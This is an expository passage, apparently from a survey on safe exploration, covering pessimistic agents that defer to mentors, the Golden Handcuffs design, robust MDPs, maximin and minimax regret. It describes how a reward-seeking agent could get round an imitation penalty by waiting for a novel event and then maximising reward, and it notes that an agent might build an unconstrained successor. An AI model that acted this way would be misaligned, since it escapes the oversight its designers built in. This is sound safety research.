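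A Bayesian agent that gives the left door a 0.9 chance of being the good one opens it, and has a regret of 1 if the right door is good. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs opens the left door with probability 0.9, so its expected regret is 0.9 if the right door is good and 0.1 if the left one is. The optimist has no reason to prefer either door, because each could have a value of 1. After the door closes behind them, all three agents are asymptotically optimal, because their later actions don't affect their reward.

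Sunehag and Hutter suggest that an agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in some environment on its list, then choose optimistically among the rest. If there were a third door that always gave 0.6, the agent would take it and have a regret of 0.4 either way. With only two doors, the first step rules out both, and the agent has to consider them again. The agent must learn which door is safe from something other than its own trials, so Ebtekar and Cohen leave exploration to mentors.

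## Expecting the worst of novelty and deferring to a mentor

A mentor is a person or program that can act in the agent's place and that the designer trusts to avoid traps. If a mentor does the exploring, the agent can treat anything new as dangerous. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents such an agent for environments as general as AIXI's. In April 2026 Ebtekar and Cohen built similar caution into an agent that maximises ordinary expected utility. They call it Golden Handcuffs.

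### Planning against the worst plausible environment

Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps Bayesian weights over a countable list of environments. At each step it collects environments, heaviest first, until their total weight exceeds a threshold β set by the designer. It then applies a maximin rule to these plausible environments, picking the policy with the best worst-case performance among them.

In the three-action game, the agent's beliefs give A, B and C weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, whatever the value of β. With β = 0.75, the agent considers only A and plays bold. With β = 0.9, it considers A and B and plays hedged, which yields at least 60 in both. With β = 0.97, it considers all three and plays steady, which guarantees 40.

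An agent this cautious learns little by itself, so it needs a rule for when to let the mentor act. It keeps a second set of weights, over policies the mentor might be following, and updates them as it observes the mentor's actions. At each step it samples one environment and one mentor policy according to its weights and calculates how much reward that policy would earn in that environment. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also does so whenever its worst-case value is 0.

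With β = 0.97 and the payoffs divided by 100, the worst-case value is 0.4. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor plays hedged, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the agent draws environment A, the mentor would earn 0.75, which is 0.35 more than the worst case. The agent asks when the margin is smaller than this advantage, which happens 17.5% of the time. Averaged over the three environments, it asks about 16% of the time.

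Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy both have positive weight, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

### Respecting precedent

Their safety result concerns *events*, which are any conditions on the history up to and including the latest action. The designer needs only a rough idea of how much computing time and memory a program would need to recognise the event to be avoided, not a definition of the event.

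For any such event E, the agent's list includes a copy of the true environment that pays 0 forever once E has happened. Until then the copy makes exactly the same predictions as the original, so no evidence can separate them, and the copy's weight stays at a fixed fraction $c$ of the original's. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the environments the agent plans against. Any action that triggers E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent is ever the first to trigger E is at most

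$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true environment. If $c$ is 1/1000 and $w$ is 1/100, keeping this risk to 1% takes a β of 0.9999999. A long opening stretch in which only the mentor acts would help, because the agent would begin with more weight on the truth.

The dogmatic prior described earlier works in nearly the same way, and its threat could keep AIXI following a bad policy forever. This agent, however, has a mentor who can trigger harmless events, and the ordinary rewards that follow rule out the copies that predicted ruin.

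In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), Cohen doubts how useful the agent would be with β set high enough for it to be trusted. The agent might never become much better than a human, and the safety result might not hold for any approximation fast enough to run. Rohin Shah, commenting under the post, compares the approach with proposals to penalise an AI system for having a large impact. A method that uses no information about what people value may be unable to rule out every catastrophe and still leave a useful agent.

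### Why copying the mentor is not enough

The pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor. That is one reason to prefer it to imitation, which looks like a simpler way to stay close to what a mentor would do. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. At any β below 1, the agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time.

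A designer could try to get the same benefit by training an imitator and then letting a second agent pursue reward, with a penalty for straying from the imitator's behaviour. Developers fine-tune language models this way. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty gives little protection if the imitator is Bayesian. Every hypothesis about the mentor has a variant that makes the same predictions until some simple event first happens, and predicts reward-maximising behaviour from then on. The mentor's behaviour before the event can't distinguish the two, so if describing the event, the utility function and a target value takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the variant has about $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. The reward-seeking agent can therefore wait for the event and then follow a nearly optimal policy, at a total penalty of about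 $\Delta$ bits, even if the mentor would never behave that way.

More training data does not lower this cost directly. It only uses up simple events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. As a fix, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

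### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has a universal prior and no worst-case rule. Its pessimism comes from the range of rewards it thinks possible. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the environments in its prior may pay anything from $-L$ to 1, where $L$ is a large number chosen by the designer. Values are scaled so that a reward of $r$ at every step has a value of $r$. Unless a mentor is already in control, the agent does the following at step $t$:

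1. With probability $t^{-1/3}$, it picks one of its mentors at random and lets that mentor act for a while.
2. Otherwise, it computes the highest expected value it could achieve under its own beliefs. If this is −1 or less, a mentor acts.
3. If the value is above −1, it takes the action that maximises expected value.

A random handover begins with probability 1/10 at step 1,000 and 1/100 at step 1,000,000. Handovers get longer as they get rarer, and with a discount factor of 0.9, one that begins at step 1,000,000 lasts about 23 steps.

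To see why the agent dislikes novelty, suppose that its current behaviour has a value of 0.9. A new plan would pay 1 at every step, unless it leads to a permanent disaster that pays $-L$ at every step. If the agent thinks the chance of disaster is $p$, the plan is worth

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1-(L+1)\,p$$

With $L = 99$ this is $1 - 100p$, so the agent refuses the plan once $p$ exceeds 0.1%. With $L = 0$ it would accept any risk up to 10%. An agent that is doing less well has more to gain, so it tolerates more risk. At a current value of 0.5 and $L = 99$, the limit is 0.5%. The agent's reluctance to risk a good position explains the name, which normally refers to pay so good that an employee can't afford to leave.

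The mentor's override has a higher threshold. If every available course of action yields at most 1 and has at least a 2% chance of disaster, the best achievable value is at most 1 − 100 × 0.02 = −1, and the mentor takes over. When only the new plan is risky, the agent carries on as before.

The same effect occurs in the three-action game. If we divide the payoffs by 100 and add a fourth environment, identical to A except that bold has a payoff of −99, a weight of 0.18% on this environment is enough to make the agent play hedged instead of bold. If bold's payoff there were 0, the weight would have to be about 19%.

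No negative reward ever arrives, so experience gradually rules out disasters in familiar situations. Ebtekar and Cohen bound the expected number of steps, over the agent's whole life, on which the value is −1 or less:

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $w$ is the weight of the true environment. With $L = 99$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w = 2^{-100}$, the limit is about 69,000 steps.

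### Performance against the best mentor

The first theorem compares the agent with its mentors. At each step, take the value that the best mentor would achieve if it took over from there, and subtract the value of the agent's own policy. Call this the shortfall $s_t$, and count it as zero if the agent is doing better. The theorem covers every mentor that the agent picks with at least some fixed probability when it explores. If the true environment has positive weight and never pays a negative reward, then

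$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t^2\Big] \;\le\; \text{constant}\times T^{2/3}\ln T$$

So the average squared shortfall per step goes to zero. Because the theorem bounds squared shortfalls, it implies a weaker but still sublinear bound on their plain sum, of order $T^{5/6}$ up to a logarithmic factor.

The exponent of −1/3 in the exploration rate balances the number of handovers against the error from seeing too little of the mentors. An agent that explores with probability $t^{-a}$ starts about $T^{1-a}$ handovers in $T$ steps, while the error grows like $T^{2a}$. These grow at the same rate when $a = 1/3$.

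The constants are so large that, with one mentor and the numbers used above, the bound is weaker than the trivial one (that no shortfall exceeds 1) until about $2 \times 10^{19}$ steps. The agent may do much better than its bound, but the theorem guarantees nothing about its performance over any realistic lifetime.

Like asymptotic optimality, this comparison excludes past losses, so an agent already in a trap would have no shortfall. The second theorem deals with keeping the agent out of traps.

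### Moments that are easy to describe

The second theorem needs a measure of how novel a moment is. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains the idea with directions to a driver on a long road. "Take exit 48,213" requires a long number, but "Take the first exit after the first bridge" is short however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver can't follow it without knowing what lies ahead.

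The *stopping complexity* of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at its end without reading further. It is low when something simple has just happened for the first time, even if the history is long and complicated. Most moments in a long routine have high stopping complexity, because a program can only single them out by counting. Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced the concept.

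Ebtekar and Cohen mostly use a related quantity, the *stopping probability* $M(h)$, the chance that a program written by coin flips would halt exactly at the end of $h$. Along any history, these probabilities add up to at most 1, so only a limited number of moments can be very novel.

To get from novelty to fear, take a program that halts at the present moment and any environment that fits the history. A fixed number of extra bits, $i$, combines them into a new environment that pays ordinary rewards until the program halts and $-L$ forever after. It fits the history as well as the old one did. Adding up all such pairs, the agent must give permanent disaster a probability of at least $2^{-i}M(h)$, so the value it expects is at most

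$$1-(L+1)\,2^{-i}M(h)$$

This is −1 or less whenever $M(h) \ge 2^{i+1}/(L+1)$, and a mentor then acts. The same calculation applies to the history with a proposed action added, so an action that would bring $M$ to this threshold is worth −1 or less. The agent acts for itself only when it has an option worth more than −1, so it never chooses such an action. Under Wyeth and Hutter's worst-case interpretation of missing probability, programs that stop producing output would also count as yielding $-L$, which would make the agent even more cautious.

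Now let E be any condition on the history that a program of $K(E)$ bits can check. "Halt the first time E holds" is only slightly longer than that program. It follows that there is a constant $C$, which doesn't depend on E or $L$, such that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the optimising policy never triggers E until one of the mentors has done so. The 2020 agent has this property only with high probability. If the mentors are themselves short programs, E can be the condition that the agent has just taken an action no mentor would take, and then the optimising policy never takes one.

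The protection extends beyond the first occurrence of E. If $L$ is a thousand times the required minimum, the optimising policy cannot cause any of the first 36 occurrences, but the theorem does not rule out its causing later ones.

### What a simple criterion can catch

The required $L$ doubles with every bit of $K(E)$. A criterion of 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, needs an $L$ above $10^{30}$. An agent with a value of 0.9 would then refuse a plan that yields 1 if it saw a one in $10^{31}$ chance of disaster. The limit on safety handovers grows in proportion to $L$, so it would be meaningless in practice. But with $L = 99$, the theorem covers only criteria for which $K(E) + C$ is at most 6 bits, which probably excludes every harm a designer cares about. The handovers eventually stop for any fixed $L$, but by Cohen and colleagues' result on simple events,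 the date of the last one grows faster with $L$ than any computable function.

Many harms also have no short description in terms of what the agent does and observes. A program that detects a poisoned river when the fish die may be fairly short, but by then the agent has long since taken the action that caused it. To stop the agent in time, E must be something like "this action will probably poison the river", and a program that checks this has to predict the action's effect on the river. michaelcohen makes the same point about the 2020 agent, saying that taking an action that eventually causes a disaster is itself an event, but perhaps a much harder one to compute.

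The agent cannot tell good surprises from bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent will not be the first to reach an achievement that has a simple description but is beyond all the mentors. They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that these mentors are safe.

### Mentors, models and approximations

Both designs rely on the mentor to avoid disaster, even in situations that the agent has created. The coin-tossing mentor shows how this can go wrong. Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure the coin is biased. A fair coin rarely causes E, but Cohen and Hutter prove that with the pessimistic agent it happens with probability 1, whatever β is. When β is close to 1, the agent almost certainly doesn't take the step that triggers E, so the mentor almost certainly does. The agent's earlier choices bring the record so close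 to E that an ordinary coin toss by the mentor triggers it. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study whether mentors can stay safe when they inherit a history made by other policies. They also warn that their agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

The newer design's safety depends less on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the mixture. The performance theorem and the limit on handovers require this assumption, but the argument from stopping probability uses only the agent's beliefs and the history. In a world that no program could simulate, the agent might predict badly or keep handing over to its mentor forever, but it would still leave simple novelties to the mentor. The 2020 agent's guarantee involves dividing by the true environment's weight, so it no longer holds if that weight is zero.

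The Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their own agent, but it is practical only when the list of environments is very simple. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies what happens when a trained predictor replaces the exact mixture. A small average error can hide a large error in one environment. For infinitely many environments, the extra error can be on the order of the training error times $2^{K}$, where $K$ is the environment's complexity in bits. At 20 bits, that is about a million times the training error. Planning makes this worse, since a planner tends to choose the branches whose value its model overestimates, much as in the optimizer's curse.

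An approximate agent can still defer at the right moments if its errors are smaller than the distance between the true value and the threshold. For example, if the threshold is −1 and its estimates are always within 0.1 of the true value, it makes the same decision as the exact agent except when the true value is between −1.1 and −0.9. But Suwandi gives a counterexample in which an approximate agent that defers at the same moments as the exact agent may still fail to avoid the event, because the two can act differently the rest of the time.

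Other researchers have looked for guarantees in simpler settings. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplies the payoffs together. Small risks compound, as they did for the exploring agents, so sublinear regret is too weak a goal here. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead requires total regret to go to zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

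Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is compatible with the 2020 agent's falling rate of questions, because that agent's safety guarantee gets weaker as the true environment gets less weight. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn online when mistakes are harmless, an agent that can ask for help can also learn it when mistakes are catastrophic, with both its regret and its rate of asking going to zero.

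## Choosing the best worst case

The pessimistic agent of 2020 used a prior to decide which environments were plausible, then prepared for the worst of them. A designer with no usable prior can still prepare for the worst environment. In a 1950 book, the statistician Abraham Wald recommended this to experimenters who have no prior or don't know what it is. His rule, *maximin*, scores each option by its lowest expected utility across a list of environments, then picks the option with the highest score. Statisticians usually count losses instead of utilities and call the same rule minimax.

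In the three-action game, the lowest payoff is 0 for bold, 20 for hedged and 40 for steady, so the agent plays steady. It would do so even if A were almost certain, because the rule doesn't use probabilities for A, B and C.

### The prior behind the worst case

A Bayesian who was certain of C would also play steady and expect 40. A general theorem explains the match. Imagine that the agent picks a policy $\pi$, possibly a randomised one, while an opponent called *nature* picks weights $w_i$ for the environments. Write $V_i^\pi$ for the policy's expected utility in environment $i$. Under broad conditions, it makes no difference who picks first:

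$$\max_\pi \min_w \sum_i w_i V_i^\pi \;=\; \min_w \max_\pi \sum_i w_i V_i^\pi$$

The left side is the maximin value. The right side is the best expected utility a policy can achieve under the *worst-case prior*, the prior that makes this best value lowest. Hansen and Sargent explain in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* that the maximin policy is therefore also optimal for a Bayesian who holds this prior. In the game, steady yields 40 everywhere, so the best expected utility is at least 40 under any prior, and it is exactly 40 when C is certain.

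The worst-case prior can spread its weight over several environments. With the two doors, for example, a maximin agent chooses by flipping a fair coin, and the corresponding worst-case prior gives each arrangement of the doors a probability of 1/2.

### Ellsberg's urns

Wald's rule is for someone who has no probabilities at all. Most people know something about the probabilities, as in the choice Ellsberg used to challenge Savage in 1961. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Another holds 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with known contents.

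No single probability distribution fits these preferences. Someone who prefers the known urn for both colours would have to give black and red each a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) explains the choice with a set of priors. Suppose the person thinks the unknown urn holds between 40 and 60 black balls, and values money in proportion to its amount. A bet on either colour from that urn is then worth $40 in the worst case, compared with $50 for the known urn.

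This person would also pay up to $10 to let a fair coin choose the colour, because the coin gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. An expected utility maximiser would never pay for a coin flip between two equally good bets. Paying for the flip violates the *independence* axiom, which requires that an agent that prefers $f$ to $g$ also prefer a mixture of $f$ and $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ and $h$, for every $h$. This person considers black and red equally good, so mixing each of them half and half with red should give two equally good bets. But black mixed with red is worth $50, while red mixed with red is just a bet on red, which is worth $40.

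Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only when $h$ has the same result in every state. Mixing with such an option can't hedge anything. They add an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Along with ordinary conditions such as transitivity and continuity, these axioms hold if and only if the agent ranks every option $f$ by

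$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

for some utility function $u$ and some credal set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all options. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution over the listed environments, the formula gives Wald's rule. If it contains only one distribution, the formula gives expected utility.

Sets between these extremes give intermediate answers. Suppose the agent in the three-action game keeps the original odds between A and B but assumes only that the probability of C is at most some limit. The worst distribution for both bold and hedged is the one that puts the probability of C at the limit, so the agent makes the same choice as a Bayesian who assigns C that probability. As the limit rises, the choice moves from bold to hedged to steady.

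### What the rule guarantees

If the actual environment is in the set the agent considers, the agent can't overestimate a policy's expected utility. It values each policy at the lowest expected utility the policy has in any environment in the set, which is no higher than the policy's expected utility in the actual environment.

This holds for all policies at once, so picking the highest-scoring one introduces no bias. The optimizer's curse arose because the highest estimate tends to be too high, but here no estimate is too high. The agent can still have large regret, as it does when it plays steady in A.

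An agent whose credal set limits the probability of C to 0.5 computes a value of 46.3 for hedged. This is a floor on the average payoff if the environment is drawn by something like a lottery in the set. The floor doesn't apply in C itself, where hedged yields only 20, because the set doesn't include certainty of C. A designer who wants a floor in every environment has to include certainty of each one in the set.

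If the set comes from data, the guarantee is only as reliable as the data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* constructs a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, say 95%, and then finds a policy with the best worst case in that region. That worst-case value is a lower bound on the policy's actual performance with at least the same probability.

### Planning many steps ahead

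Engineers often estimate the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process from limited data, and small errors in them can change the best policy. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, apply the maximin rule to this problem. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the designer specifies a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible probabilities for the next state. The value of a state is then the solution of the *robust Bellman equation*:

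$$V(s) = \max_a \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The ordinary Bellman equation is the same without the minimum, because it uses a single $p$ for each state and action.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 per step by driving fast and 0.7 by driving slowly. At each fast step it breaks down with probability $q$, after which it earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, driving slowly is worth 7 and driving fast is worth $1/(0.1 + 0.9q)$. At an estimated $q$ of 0.02, driving fast is worth 8.5 and looks better. But if the data are consistent with any $q$ between 0.01 and 0.05, the worst case for driving fast is 6.9, so the robust policy is to drive slowly. If $q$ is really 0.01, this policy has a regret of about 2.2.

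A program can solve the equation by starting from any guess for $V$ and repeatedly replacing it with the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. The extra work is finding the worst $p$ for each state and action. For sets that contain every distribution within some KL divergence of an estimate, this reduces to a search over one number. Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost". In Iyengar's early timings, however, the robust method took about twice as long as the ordinary one with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

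Iyengar also measured how much robustness reduces reward, using randomly generated problems about when to stop a process. With sets at the 95% confidence level, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimated probabilities were right, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times the ordinary policy's. He suggests that the two policies may differ in only a few critical states, and calls the experiments preliminary.

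### When worst cases don't fit together

The robust Bellman equation finds a worst case separately for each state and action, then combines them. This gives the right answer only if nature could choose all those worst cases together. It can if its choice at one point never limits its choices at another. Iyengar calls this assumption *rectangularity*, a name from earlier work by the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider.

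Another of Ellsberg's urns shows how the calculation can go wrong. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, tells the agent whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. A bet that pays $90 on red is worth $30, because a third of the balls are red whatever the mix of blue and green.

If the probability of blue is $b$, the ball is not green with probability $1/3 + b$, and a ball that isn't green is red with probability $(1/3)/(1/3+b)$. The product of these two probabilities is 1/3 for any fixed $b$, but the recursion allows a different $b$ at each stage. With $b = 0$ at the first stage and $b = 2/3$ at the second, both factors are 1/3 and the product is 1/9. The agent would therefore value the bet at $10 and be willing to sell it for $11.

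The $10 is still a valid lower bound, since adding impossible combinations to the set cannot raise the minimum. The agent is safe but too cautious, yet if the designer keeps the stages linked, the recursion no longer applies, and the agent may want to abandon its original plan halfway through. Nilim and El Ghaoui say that the version in which nature chooses all the probabilities once seems hard to solve, so they solve the version in which nature can choose again at every step and use its value as a cautious bound. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) examines the connections between these two kinds of formulation.

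Whether nature can choose again depends on the application. Iyengar contrasts road traffic, where delays may well have changed by the time a driver returns to the same junction, with data networks, where a message can return to the same node before conditions have changed. The distinction matters for policies that learn, but Iyengar proves that it doesn't affect the value of a policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

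### Why the agent may never learn

A maximin agent may not learn even if nature chooses only once. Suppose the three-action game lasts 100 rounds in one fixed environment. Playing steady throughout guarantees 4,000. Playing hedged once as a test and then playing the best action yields 9,975 in A but only 3,980 in C. The maximin agent prefers 4,000 to 3,980, so it never runs the test. It gives up a gain of 5,975 in A to avoid a loss of 20 in C.

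Recent work on learning in robust Markov decision processes sets a different goal. The agent practises in a *nominal* environment with unknown probabilities, and looks for the policy with the best worst case in a set of environments around it. *ORVIT* (2025) and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) both measure its progress by *robust regret*. If $W(\pi)$ is the worst-case value of policy $\pi$ and $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent uses in episode $k$, robust regret over $K$ episodes is

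$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\max_\pi W(\pi) - W(\pi_k)\big]$$

Robust regret differs from regret in the actual environment. If the set around the nominal environment is A, B and C, an agent that always plays steady has zero robust regret, even when it is losing 60 per round in A.

Low robust regret is also hard to reach when the worst case depends on events that rarely happen in training. A robot might fall once in a million training runs, but once in a hundred under the worst dynamics in the set. After 10,000 training runs it has probably never fallen, so it has no data on how to get up. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) measures this difficulty with a *supremal visitation ratio*, which compares how often the agent reaches a state under worst-case and nominal dynamics. The paper constructs problems in which no method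 learns efficiently because the ratio is too large. When the ratio is moderate, the paper's algorithms learn efficiently, and their regret grows with the ratio and the number of episodes at the best possible rate.

When several agents are learning, each one's worst case also depends on what the others do. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) studies this problem with large numbers of states. It describes learning by interaction as substantially harder than learning from a simulator, because the agents have to balance exploration against reward and each observation depends on earlier ones.

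### How much depends on the set

Under the maximin rule, the designer doesn't have to judge how likely each environment is but must still decide which environments to include, and that decision can matter just as much. Without C on the list, the agent hedges, as the pessimistic agent did when it considered only A and B. If the designer keeps C and adds an environment D where the payoff is 10 for steady and 15 for the other actions, the worst cases are 0, 15 and 10, and the agent hedges again, however far-fetched D is.

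If the list of possible environments is long, the worst-case rule can fail to distinguish between policies. When rewards are never negative, a single environment that gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does makes every policy's worst case 0. The list of all computable environments includes such an environment. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoided this problem only by using its prior to shorten the list.

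Nate Soares gives an example of excessive caution in the post *Knightian uncertainty*, whose title is a common name for uncertainty to which an agent can't assign a single probability. Two people have already played a tennis match, so the right credence that a given player won is either 0 or 1, but the agent doesn't know which. A bookmaker offers odds of a billion to one on whichever player the agent names. If the agent's set of credences includes both 0 and 1, either bet loses the stake in the worst case, so the agent refuses both.

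The example is less damaging to the maximin rule if the agent can randomise. If it stakes $1 on a player chosen by a fair coin, it has an even chance of winning a billion dollars whoever won the match, so under the rule it should accept. But it must commit before the coin lands, because if it reconsiders afterwards, it faces a bet on one named player and will refuse again.

### Whether the agent treats nature as an enemy

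Soares's main objection is that a maximin agent acts as if the worst case were certain, however favorable the outcomes have been so far. A Bayesian agent also becomes defensive when it learns that it faces an opponent, but it can relax when there is none. The hundred-round game supports this objection, because a smaller set would make the agent bolder, but an agent that plays steady never sees anything that could shrink its set.

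He also argues that the rule is less cautious than it seems. In one example, there are two boxes, each with two drawers, and the agent must pick a drawer without knowing which box it has.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer A | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,300 (average +$3) | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,500 (average +$5) |
| Drawer B | gain $2 | gain $10 |

A maximin agent that is uncertain about the box but trusts the odds inside it compares the drawers' worst-case average payoffs, $3 for A and $2 for B. It opens drawer A, which loses $1,000 ninety-nine times out of a hundred. A Bayesian who thinks the boxes equally likely compares averages of $4 for A and $6 for B, and opens drawer B. The maximin agent is cautious only about which environment in its set it faces. Within each environment, it judges a choice by its average payoff, so it may accept a gamble that usually loses.

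A defender of maximin can answer that the set was too small. If it also allowed the chance of the big prize to be 0.9% instead of 1%, opening drawer A in the first box would lose about $97 on average, and the agent would open drawer B. Soares would rather put the caution into the utilities, by making a $1,000 loss count for more than a $1,000 gain. That also fixes this example, but it doesn't help someone who has no idea which box is more likely. He accepts maximin as a rule of thumb for people, who tend to be overconfident.

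*Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring, 2009) answers the charge of paranoia by arguing that the agent doesn't believe the worst distribution in its set. With Ellsberg's unknown urn, the worst composition has few black balls if the agent bets on black and few red balls if it bets on red. The agent doesn't believe both, and its belief is the whole set. Hansen and Sargent likewise treat worst-case probabilities, which depend on the agent's utilities and options, as a device for finding a robust policy.

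This reply defends the agent's beliefs, but the agent may still behave poorly. Nehring agrees, and says that criticism should target the choices themselves. He thinks maximin isn't robust enough, because a decision can depend entirely on one extreme distribution among many reasonable ones.

Defenders of imprecise probability also ask what critics would use instead of a set of probabilities. One old answer is to give possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favors one over another. Nehring points out that the result depends on how the possibilities are described. If A, B and C each get one third, the agent in the three-action game hedges. If the designer instead lists "A" and "not A", gives each one half, and divides the second half equally between B and C, bold is worth 62.5 and hedged 57.5, so the agent plays bold. The maximin choice is the same under either description.

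An agent that uses a set of distributions doesn't have to use maximin, either. The economist Truman Bewley and the statistician Peter Walley developed a weaker rule, under which one option is better than another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set and higher under some. If the set contains every distribution over A, B and C, this rule can't rank the three actions, because each is best in at least one of them. Another rule, which goes back to Leonid Hurwicz, scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. In the game, steady wins only if the worst case gets more than about 64% of the weight. With 60%, hedged wins with a score of 42, but its payoff in C is 20, so the agent loses the lower-bound guarantee.

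Nehring's own proposal compares each option with the alternatives. For each extreme distribution in the set, it rescales expected utility so that the best available option scores 1 and the worst reasonable one scores 0. It then chooses the option with the highest minimum score. Hedged scores 0.58 in A, 1 in B and 0.5 in C, while bold and steady each score 0 in at least one of the three, so the rule prefers hedged to both. An agent that can randomise plays hedged about 92% of the time and steady otherwise.

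The drawback is that options the agent would never take can affect its choice. If bold becomes unavailable, the same agent divides its choice evenly between hedged and steady. Nehring accepts this because he thinks robustness is a property of choosing an option from a particular set, not of the option itself.

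## Minimising the largest regret

In 1951 Savage proposed judging each option by its regret, rather than its payoff, in each environment. His rule, *minimax regret*, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The regrets in the three-action game are as follows.

| Action | A | B | C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bold | 0 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| hedged | 25 | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| steady | 60 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

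The agent hedges. A maximin agent would play steady and ignore the 60 it gives up in A.

Minimising the largest regret removes some of maximin's problems. The far-fetched environment D, which gives a reward of 10 for steady and 15 for the other actions, made the maximin agent hedge. It does not affect this agent's choice, because no action has a regret above 5 in it. Every policy has zero regret in an environment that gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does. The agent also has a reason to learn. Over a hundred rounds in one fixed environment, playing steady throughout has a regret of 6,000 in A. Playing hedged once and then the best action has a total regret of at most 25, so the agent runs the test that the maximin agent did not run.

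The rule still needs a limited list of environments. Consider a lock that gives a reward of 1 at every step if the agent enters the right code on its first try, and jams otherwise. However the agent randomises, there is some $k$-bit code that it enters first with probability at most $2^{-k}$. A list of all computable environments includes a lock for every code of every length, so every policy has regrets arbitrarily close to 1, and the rule can't rank the policies.

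### A game against nature

An agent that can randomise can bring its largest expected regret below 25. If it hedges with probability 8/9 and plays bold with probability 1/9, its expected regret is 25 × 8/9 = 22.2 in A, 1.1 in B and 20 × 8/9 + 40 × 1/9 = 22.2 in C. Playing bold more often would raise the regret in C, and playing it less often would raise the regret in A.

No policy can guarantee a regret below 22.2. Suppose the environment is drawn at random, A with probability 4/9 and C with probability 5/9. Bold then has an average regret of 40 × 5/9 = 22.2, hedged has the same, and steady has 26.7. Every policy therefore averages at least 22.2, so its regret must be at least that high in A or in C. This prior is called *least favourable* because the lowest average regret that an agent who knows the prior can achieve is higher under this one than under any other. If the environment were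 always A, for example, the agent would play bold and have no regret.

As with maximin, the agent and nature play a game in which neither side gains by moving second. Game theorists say that such a game has a *value*, which here is 22.2. Under maximin, nature chose certainty of C because that gave the agent its lowest utility. Here nature chooses differently, because an agent that is certain of C plays steady and has no regret.

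Knowing the least favourable prior is not enough to determine the agent's policy. A Bayesian agent with this prior, whose weights are 4/9 and 5/9, is indifferent between bold and hedged. If it always plays bold, its regret in C is 40. Only playing hedged with probability 8/9 and bold with probability 1/9 keeps its regret down to 22.2 in every environment.

### Options that nobody takes

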